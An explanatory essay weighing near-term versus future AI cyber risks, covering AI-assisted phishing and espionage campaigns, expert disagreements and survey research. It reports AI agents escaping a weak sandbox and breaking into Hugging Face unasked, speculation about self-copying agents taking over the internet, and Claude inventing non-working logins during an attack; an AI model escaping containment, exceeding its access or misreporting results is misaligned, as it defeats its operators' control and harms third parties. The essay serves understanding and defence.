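# Present and future cybersecurity risks from AI: which should come first?

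## What is being compared when experts weigh present and future AI cyber risks?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. Criminals and state hackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to write deceptive emails, look for flaws in software and produce malicious code, while defenders use much the same models to find those flaws first and fix them. Because the models are improving quickly, specialists also worry about attacks that no one can carry out today, including attacks that an AI system might start without anyone telling it to.

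Money and staff are limited, and experts disagree about which AI cyber risks should get them first. Some think the larger threat is what attackers already do with AI, while others think it is what much more capable systems could later do, or let people do. This dispute is usually called "near-term versus long-term", which causes a fair amount of confusion. Clearing it up requires some terms that are easiest to learn by following one attack from start to finish.

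### An ordinary intrusion

Suppose a criminal gang decides to extort a mid-sized logistics company. It begins with reconnaissance, learning who works there, which suppliers the company uses and which of its machines anyone on the internet can reach. Next it has to get in, often by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks an employee into handing over a password or running malicious software (malware). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on such threats, noted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) that phishing is an important way for ransomware gangs to gain their first access.

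The other common way in is through the software itself. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone break its security. To use it, the gang needs an exploit, a working method of turning the flaw into access or damage. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a fix, called a patch, for customers to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and even careful customers are open to attack. Finding zero-days takes skill, but attackers can often do without them because many customers are slow to install patches. According to the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), system owners are in a race to deal with each newly disclosed flaw before attackers start exploiting it, which now takes only days.

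If the phishing email works, the gang controls one employee's laptop, which is rarely worth much alone. It installs software to keep its access, gains wider permissions and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) until it reaches the servers that matter. It copies out contracts and payroll records (exfiltration). Then it runs ransomware, malware that scrambles the company's files so that only the gang can unlock them, and demands payment. Some of the machines may also end up in a botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled together and typically used to flood websites with traffic or disguise the source of other attacks.

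AI helps at some of these stages far more than at others. The table below gives two kinds of evidence. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC estimated how much AI would add to different attackers' abilities over the following two years, on a scale of "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", from lowest to highest. The table shows its estimates for the middle group of attackers, which includes organised crime. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, searched research papers and incident reports for signs of AI at each stage.

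| Stage | NCSC's 2024 estimate for organised criminals | Evidence of AI use that Guo and colleagues found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Real attacks |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Real attacks on a large scale |
| Preparing malware and exploits | Minimal uplift | Real attacks, mostly simple ones |
| Keeping a foothold | No estimate | Research only |
| Widening access, lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Mostly research, with some real theft of login details |
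| Stealing data or doing damage | Uplift (for exfiltration) | Real attacks on a large scale |

The strong result in the last row needs careful reading. As Guo and colleagues point out, most incident reports describe only the final damage, so an attack can count as AI-enhanced even if nobody knows which part of it the AI helped with. The weak results in the middle rows are easier to explain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. People therefore stayed in charge of the overall operation, and as of February 2026 the report had found no real attack that an AI system had carried out alone from beginning to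 end.

### Misuse, jumps and marginal risk

Present misuse means people using existing AI systems to carry out or speed up cyberattacks. All the real attacks in the table are examples.

A capability jump is an increase in AI hacking ability that is well above the earlier trend, or large enough to make new kinds of attack possible. An increase can meet the second condition without meeting the first, because an attack has several stages and all of them must succeed. If an AI system has one try at each of seven independent stages and a 70% chance of passing each one, it completes the whole attack about 8% of the time. At 90% per stage it succeeds about 48% of the time, and at 99% about 93%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real attackers can retry and a person can step in when the system gets stuck. But they show how an unattended attack could go from rarely working to being reliable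 enough for criminals to use while the underlying skill improves steadily.

In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI during the two years it covered, but added that one could matter a good deal for malware and zero-day exploits. The assumption is reasonable for a two-year forecast, but it means the forecast is not evidence that a breakthrough was unlikely. By May 2025, the NCSC was telling readers to expect technical surprise.

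Marginal risk is the harm AI adds beyond what attackers would do without it. If a ransomware gang used to hit ten companies a year and hits 14 with AI's help, the marginal risk is the harm to the extra four, plus any added damage to the original ten. If the gang still hits ten and only uses AI to replace someone it paid to write phishing emails, AI plays a part in every attack but adds almost no harm. Attackers already do serious harm without AI. In 2024 the NCSC singled out the ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to Britain's National Health Service, for its significant impact on citizens, and ransomware gangs were causing that kind of harm before AI tools were much use to them.

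AI's effect on present cyber harm is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the world without AI. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing, but was probably secondary to other causes in the rise of data theft. They also warned that better detection by defenders can look like an increase in attacks.

How risk is defined can bias the comparison. Guo and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, which suits a study of criminals and spies but excludes any attack that an AI system begins without a person intending it. A comparison of present and future risks that uses this definition therefore leaves out part of the future risk.

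### Three questions under one label

The distinction between near-term and long-term risk combines three questions: when the harm comes, how large it is, and whether a person or the AI system itself starts the attack. The answers can combine in different ways, but people tend to answer all three at once. They usually picture the near-term risk as a criminal who uses a chatbot to do damage of a familiar size, and the long-term risk as a runaway AI system that causes a catastrophe. Some of the other combinations have already occurred.

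*Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a single attacker used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to breach nine Mexican government bodies and steal sensitive records. The account is second-hand, from researchers at the firm Gambit Security, so the details deserve some caution. If it is right, one person using commercial products did severe damage to a national government, without a jump in AI capability or an AI system escaping human control.

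The opposite case came in July 2026, when AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems three days later. This is at least close to loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. But OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or services, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the economic damage minimal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. People usually treat this kind of event as a long-term risk, but it has already happened once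 on a modest scale.

Very large future attacks started by people are also easy to overlook. A state or criminal gang could use a much more capable model that does exactly what its users want. The NCSC had such attackers in mind in 2025, when it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Who starts the attack matters because training a model to follow its operator's intentions is a sensible precaution against loss of control, but it doesn't prevent an attack the operator intends.

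For some experts, "long-term" refers to possible improvements in defence, not to runaway systems or catastrophe. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term but might strengthen defenders over the longer term, given sustained investment.

### How two years became a few months

A further problem with timing is that "near-term" no longer covers the same risks. In January 2024 the NCSC used the phrase for the next two years, and its May 2025 assessment again looked about two years ahead, to 2027. On 22 June 2026 its chief executive and his counterparts from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a warning to business leaders. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they wrote that they expected frontier models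 (the most capable AI models at a given date) to exceed industry's expectations, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

In September Amodei gave a similar timeline for a far more drastic risk. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In October Anthropic said that models could become able to copy themselves across the internet by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, according to The Indian Express's *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that other experts doubt such a takeover is feasible.

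These horizons refer to different things. The NCSC's two-year forecast was mostly about familiar attacks becoming more frequent and more polished. The Five Eyes agencies were describing a general change in what attackers and defenders can do. Amodei was writing about one specific catastrophe, which he said could happen but gave no probability for. Comparing the dates therefore doesn't show that a single danger has come closer by some number of months.

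Still, Amodei's scenario is a near-term risk as the NCSC used the term in 2024, and it falls within a period for which a hospital or a power company is already setting its budget. A security manager who thinks an internet-wide botnet is decades away and one who fears it next summer can both truthfully say they are focusing on the near term, but they will buy quite different things.

### What scholars proposed instead

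Researchers who study the wider effects of AI encountered this confusion years earlier. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a "presentist" and a "futurist" faction among AI experts and looked for common ground between them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that seeing the two sets of concerns as disconnected was a mistake. In their view, policies and collaborations for today's problems could significantly affect later outcomes, and people working on those problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by people focused on the long term.

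Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the division apart. They found that writers were using it for four separate choices:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further off
- certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or on speculative ones
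- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or mainly the very large ones

Each is a matter of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to specify which they meant and to state the assumptions behind their priorities. They illustrated what happens otherwise with a dispute over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon.

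Their scheme carries over to cybersecurity fairly well. Capabilities and impacts both concern timing, but they are worth separating because medical records that a thief takes with today's tools can embarrass or endanger people for the rest of their lives. Extremity concerns the size of the impacts. None of the four covers who starts the attack, which a list for cybersecurity should include after the Hugging Face incident.

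The three questions about cyber risk leave out certainty, which may account for more of the disagreement than any of them. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the tension between extreme harms and well-understood ones was a central driver of the whole divide. Ransomware attacks already harm people and cost them money, whereas a botnet spanning the internet has so far done neither. How much effort to put into preventing one today depends heavily on how one treats a harm that could be enormous but might never happen.

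## Why do some experts put today's attacks first and others future AI?

Specialists who put today's attacks first think attackers already succeed too easily, and that the work of stopping them is well understood but badly behind schedule. Few of them deny that AI will get better at hacking. Specialists who put future AI first often share this view of today's attacks and defenses, but worry that much more capable models will arrive before anyone finishes the defensive work.

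### Easy targets

Tony Anscombe, chief security evangelist at the security company ESET, argues in Computer Weekly's *ESET: Don't fear the 'AI Terminator'* that criminals don't bother with attacks that run themselves because "there's a lot of low-hanging fruit already". Basic scans of the internet keep turning up poorly secured remote-access systems. So criminals use AI for dull jobs such as polishing phishing emails, imitating executives in messages and hunting for stolen passwords.

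Research on cybercriminals also supports putting today's attacks first. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* (2026), "dark AI" products, which sellers advertise as models made for crime, caused some early excitement but had little impact. Most forum members lacked the basic skills to use AI tools effectively for crime. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Jiwon Lim concluded that defenders who fixate on hypothetical AI-made zero-days, which are attacks on previously unknown software flaws, risk "preparing for the wrong fight". Lim reported that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware and that many succeeded with stolen or leaked passwords,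 which leave an attacker little need for a zero-day.

This explains fairly well why criminals have not needed advanced AI so far, but it is weaker as a prediction of what they will do if advanced AI becomes cheap. Some weak systems remain unattacked because gangs don't have enough skilled people to attack them all. An AI system that did those people's work would let a gang reach far more victims, even if it were no cleverer than a human hacker. The think tank IAPS predicted roughly this in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. IAPS expected automated attacks to be highly opportunistic and to exploit years of underinvestment and unfinished repairs.

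Anscombe's reasoning also applies only to attackers who don't much care whom they hit, such as a gang that wants money and can move on to an easier victim. An intelligence service targeting a particular ministry can't switch in this way. Anscombe himself says that ESET's researchers have begun to trace more sophisticated AI techniques to state-aligned groups.

### Known controls

Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, thinks familiar methods can also contain AI agents. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* as saying that companies can monitor what agents do, limit their permissions, look for odd behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. Hartman accepts that this means losing some capability and speed, but considers the trade-off normal in cybersecurity.

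The Hugging Face intrusion gives him some support. Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tested frontier models' hacking ability, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* (2026) that basic, known practices would have stopped it. OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep them away from other systems, but the sandbox was weak and apparently nobody was watching. However, Saxe limited this judgement to the models of mid-2026. He expects today's precautions to be inadequate within a year, because developers want to train agents on longer and more realistic tasks, which means giving them more access to the outside world.

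Organisations that might be attacked have their own known controls. Lim recommends quick patching, stronger login checks and dividing networks so that an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the rest. Security staff call this approach defence in depth, which means building several layers of protection and assuming that any one of them will fail.

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubts that layered defences will hold against attackers who adapt and work at large scale. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his view that such attackers cause this strategy, known as defence in depth, to break down. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, so that one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A human team that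 makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of success, while an automated attacker that makes 2,000 has about an 86% chance.

Lim draws the opposite conclusion, because every layer is also a chance to catch the attacker. Which of them is right probably depends on the organisation. Two thousand attempts leave many traces, and a company that monitors its network can shut the attacker out after the first few dozen. The three layers will protect a company much less if nobody reads the logs it collects.

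### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) gave the most developed argument for building on existing defences. They argued that training AI models to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable, because the harm comes from how an attacker combines many innocent-looking tasks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, does not show whether the user is a marketer or a phisher. They concluded that the main defences belong "downstream", where attacks reach their targets. That means using email filters, browser protections and staff training against phishing, and strengthening existing programmes for finding software vulnerabilities.

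They added that defenders need powerful AI for this work. Google, for instance, had built language models into its fuzzing tools, which automatically test software for security problems, and found flaws that traditional methods had missed. If developers made their models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not rule out a catastrophic loss of control, but they called it speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real chance was always either 0% or 100%, and better measurements settled which. Putting downstream defences first is partly a hedge against this uncertainty, because a better-protected power grid is harder for both criminals and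 misbehaving AI systems to break into.

One step of their argument has since been tested. They expected a badly behaved system to fail first in low-stakes settings, where its developer would shut it down and redesign it. Saxe's account of the Hugging Face case matches the prediction that the first failures would be low-stakes. OpenAI's models had broken out of containment before, but those cases stayed inside the company. OpenAI noticed them and thought it had fixed the problem. Then the models broke out again and reached another company.

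In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that attackers can adopt AI without the organisational changes that slow its spread through the economy. They expected under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition. They still preferred investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to restricting AI models. But they also described governments' record on resilience as underwhelming, so someone who accepts their argument but doubts that governments will improve still has reason to fear more capable models.

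### The cyberwar precedent

Sceptics distrust the new warnings about AI because security experts have predicted disaster before. Tom Johansmeyer's *AI and Cyber* (2025), a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that fear of AI attacks is following the same path as fear of cyberwar. It traced the older fear to Arquilla and Ronfeldt's *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), a paper from the research organisation RAND, and said the fear lasted nearly 20 years before Thomas Rid explained what was wrong with it.

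Rid (2012), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, argued that cyberwar had never happened and was unlikely to happen. He defined it strictly, as a potentially lethal, political act of force carried out through malicious code to compel someone to do something. Rid found that no known case met this definition, and he classified politically motivated hacking as sabotage, espionage and subversion. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013), in *Book Review*, found the expanded version of the argument convincing.

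Arquilla and Ronfeldt used "cyberwar" to describe how armies win by knowing more than the enemy, which is not what most people mean by it now. Their favourite example was the Mongols of the thirteenth century, whose riders kept commanders in daily contact across hundreds of miles. Attacks on an enemy's communications were part of the idea, but they thought an army might sometimes wage cyberwar with quite simple technology. The prediction that failed was a different one, that a surprise attack through computer networks, usually called a "cyber Pearl Harbor", would have a large effect on a conflict between states.

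Rid's conclusion also depends on how he defines war. John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* that strategic theorists' understanding of force, violence and lethality is too uncertain to settle whether cyberwar counts as war. The label matters little for deciding where to spend money, since an attack can do great harm without being an act of war.

The predicted strategic damage did not arrive. Saxe, who worked as a defence contractor when such predictions were common, pointed to manual controls as a reason. When Russian hackers cut the power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, operators restored it within about four hours by running the grid by hand. Better AI would not remove that backup. A shortage of skilled cyber operators may have been another obstacle, and AI agents could remove that one. Saxe thought that one person directing very many agents, alongside a physical military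 operation, might make cyberwar real for the first time, though he did not hold the view strongly. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe should be able to explain which of the earlier obstacles no longer applies.

Schneier's views have shifted. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025), he said "I'm not worried" about AI's effect on cyber risk, though he expected attacks to improve and found the interim "kind of scary". Six months later, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he wrote that everyone panicking about the new models was correct about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. The models could now turn flaws into working exploits without human help. He feared a world in which zero-day exploits are cheap and many attackers can do far more than their own skills allow. That world is closer to a much larger version of Rid's sabotage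 and espionage than to a cyber Pearl Harbor, so Schneier could hold both views consistently.

### Slow repairs

Experts who put future AI first worry mainly that AI is advancing faster than governments can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while the US Congress can take several years to act on anything. He thought even the encouraging new policies were at least a year behind. He also thought Mythos Preview had shown that the cyber risks were real, and that biological risks and risks from AI systems acting on their own might soon follow.

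Amodei's proposals focused more on the present than his forecasts did. He wanted independent testing of the most capable models and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous ones. He thought policy should address the dangers now emerging and prepare to respond faster to later ones, rather than try to get ahead of them. At least in June, he and the experts who put today's attacks first disagreed more about how fast the danger was growing than about whether to start with dangers people could see.

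Organisations that run old software, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge" organisations, have a similar problem with speed. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), these under-resourced organisations face AI-assisted attackers but cannot absorb AI defences themselves. One reason is that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, and according to Bengio and colleagues there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools. Attackers can try any tool they like. Kemba Walden, a former acting US National Cyber Director, focused on the lack of preparation in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (2026).

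Even rich companies can struggle to fix the flaws that AI finds. Techdirt describes a Microsoft meeting at which engineers heard that Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them. In April 2026 alone, it found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. The engineers had about two weeks of access left, and their manager treated 31 May as the day the rest of the world would have caught up.

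Those numbers are alarming, but they also reflect progress. The flaws were in SharePoint before anyone used AI to look for them, and Microsoft was learning about them while it still had a chance to fix them before attackers used them. Saxe argued more broadly that defenders had fixed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities with AI's help, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known bugs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* even predicts that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage. The delay matters because a patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and an old machine whose maker no longer issues patches may never get one.

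### Rare events

Records of past losses can mislead if most of the damage comes from events that happen once in several decades. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of an attack costing 200 times as much as an ordinary year's cybercrime. Such attacks would do most of the damage in the long run, yet two out of three 20-year records would include none.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a version of this argument to Transformer. She said that nobody has a database of what happens when systems like these interact, so people may feel safer than they are, and that some mistakes could be too serious to correct afterwards. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues similarly about AI in general that even a low probability of harm can justify attention if the harm would be grave enough. The paper was a reply to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's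 AI doomsday.

John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI, a research organisation, was less worried, based on the record of past attacks. He told Transformer that NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, may have been the costliest cyberattack in history at $10 billion. Very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. Those losses are serious, but they give little reason to expect a much bigger attack. However, every attack in the record depended on scarce human hackers, so the record shows only how much damage attacks do under a limit that AI may remove.

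Arguing from rare events is also risky, because it can make almost any imagined disaster look urgent. Johansmeyer quotes the security researcher James Lewis, who thought a cyber catastrophe made a gripping story but was "of dubious value as a basis for policymaking". Forecasters can answer this objection only by explaining how the disaster would happen. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, complained that Amodei did not do this in his botnet warning.

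### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can close a criminal's account, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It cannot do any of this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. If such a model turns out to be very good at hacking, attackers who have copied it will still be able to use it.

This seems to be part of the reasoning behind the Five Eyes warning of June 2026. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the agencies believe powerful hacking capabilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. For people who put future AI first, that is a reason to act before a release, since a release is harder to reverse than most mistakes in security policy.

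Kapoor and Narayanan start from the same fact, that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, but favour a different policy. They argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, so the urgent task is to use that time to fix weak systems. Saxe thought the US government was wrong to delay the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because defenders were making better use of AI vulnerability-finding than attackers were. A delay could still help if the right people get the model first and use the time well, as Microsoft's engineers were trying to do. But a delay does little for organisations that have no access to the model, or no staff to act on what it finds.

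### From tests to real attacks

Researchers can usually see a new hacking ability in tests before criminals use it, so experts who put future AI first treat test results as an early warning. At a conference covered by Computer Weekly, Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute, said a frontier model had carried out all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimated that a skilled professional would need 20 hours for the same work. No model had done it before, and within weeks the institute was testing a second.

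Lim answered in the spring of 2026 that a significant gap remained between what models can do in a laboratory and what attackers actually use. Tests leave out some of the conditions attackers face. Saxe, for instance, said that models could now complete a whole attack but not very stealthily, a weakness that matters much more when a security team is watching.

The gap has narrowed since then. In July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, and Johnson reports that agents from Anthropic and Meta also reached the open internet. These were accidents by AI developers using their own models, so they don't show that criminals can do the same. But they make it hard to argue that test results are a poor guide to what AI agents can do on real networks.

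Confident doubts about AI's hacking abilities have also become outdated quickly. In October 2025 Halstead described the ability needed to attack the most important infrastructure as "a very high capability bar", and Schneier said that early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own had produced poor results. Both descriptions were reasonable for the models of the time. By the following spring a model had taken over a whole simulated company network, although that is much easier than attacking a well-defended power grid.

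### Do warnings crowd out practical work?

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, thinks talk of an AI apocalypse is a distraction. He told Johnson that the recent incidents deserved to be taken seriously, but that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when businesses should be hardening their systems and policymakers should be discussing solutions. Lim and Johansmeyer also warn of distraction, and in the 2013 book version of *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Rid made much the same complaint about talk of cyberwar.

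Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested a version of this causal claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

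In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the studies, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

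The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

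One result in the second study did suggest distraction. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

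This is fairly good evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion. But Guerrero-Saade was talking about practical work, and the experiments measured public concern, not security budgets. Security teams have limited time, so work on one risk can displace work on another even if people can worry about both. The immediate harms in the study were also mostly problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses rather than cyberattacks, and a few headlines in one survey are a much weaker influence than months of news coverage and questions from the board.

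Better evidence would come from tracking whether organisations patch faster or slower after a prominent warning, and what they cut to pay for any new programme. The Microsoft meeting is a single case, but it is evidence against the claim that warnings about future AI distract from today's security work. The company's engineers were rushing to fix ordinary software because they expected outsiders to have a similar model within weeks. A warning about future AI probably does most good when it comes with a deadline and a list of things to repair, because a hospital's security manager can do very little with a warning that AI might take over the internet.

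### Who gains from each story

People on each side accuse the other of having something to sell. When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. Schneier called the Mythos launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic", and suggested that OpenAI then announced an equally frightening model to win back attention. Martin saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October warning about self-copying models, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

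Amodei rejects the idea that public fear of AI is a matter of marketing. He wrote in June that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. He also asked for rules that would let the government block his own company's models, which would be odd if his only aim were to sell them. But strict rules can benefit a large company that can afford to comply with them, so his proposals don't rule out self-interest.

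Those who put today's attacks first also have products to sell. ESET and SentinelOne sell protection against the attacks companies face now, and Hartman is chief strategy officer at Merlin Group, a cybersecurity business. Anscombe advises smaller firms to consider outsourcing their monitoring to specialist providers, which may well be good advice but also benefits the industry. Consultants can charge for preparing a client for either future. Saxe has founded a security company and is recruiting for a proposed observatory to track AI cyber risk.

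Vendors' statistics deserve the same suspicion as AI companies' forecasts. Lim cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise between 2024 and 2025 in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but she points out that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. The figure is also a poor measure of marginal risk, the additional risk due to AI. Arguments for putting today's attacks first depend heavily on vendors' data, because security companies see far more attacks than anyone else.

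People's interests don't always favor one side. Guerrero-Saade works for a security vendor, but he also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). He called the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence, and this criticism is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for a company he advises.

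Commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. Schneier handled this well in his post on Mythos. He dismissed the launch as publicity, then looked at what others could reproduce. The security company Aisle had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models that were already public. That weakened Anthropic's claim to have something unique, but it made the underlying problem look worse, because withholding one model would not stop attackers from finding such flaws with others.

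## What are attackers doing with AI today?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known attack run largely by AI. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's own Claude Code to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

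Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting through the stolen data. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

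The company based its estimate on the number and pace of the requests, so the percentage measures labour. People made the decisions that mattered most, and we can't infer from the percentage how the campaign would have gone without them. It also doesn't measure how much risk AI added, since state hackers were breaking into ministries and technology companies long before they had AI. The small amount of human time each attempt took does seem new.

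Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers complained mostly about missing evidence. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious file samples, that security companies often publish so others can search their networks for the same intruder. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate, and describes general scepticism that the claimed efficiency gains made a significant difference.

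These are fair complaints, but they affect some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The company could read the attackers' requests and Claude's answers, so it had better evidence of what the AI did than almost any victim has. Its evidence about who the attackers were was probably weaker, and outsiders couldn't check either kind of evidence.

### Fewer people, more agents

Ten months later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and this time Anthropic published technical traces for several of them. Four of the cases show how people and AI divided the work.

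| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian state-linked spies | Built and repaired attack tools, ran phishing campaigns, organised stolen data | Chose each target, refined the AI's instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Hunted for usable logins, explored victims' systems, extracted data | Set general goals, demanded payment | Several large breaches, one of which exposed about 200 customers of a single software provider |
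| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Looked for zero-days, surveyed targets and gathered intelligence around the clock | Built the system, used its findings, took part in break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted and bulk student data stolen from one of them |
| One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | Helped write tools, surveyed targets, checked findings | Chose political targets, published stolen data | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

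The hacktivist's case is perhaps the most disturbing, although little money was involved. Acting alone, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that political campaigns use. They then combined the stolen records with older leaks to build a search engine, which would have taken a team of programmers a few years ago. It let anyone look up people linked to a political movement the hacktivist opposed.

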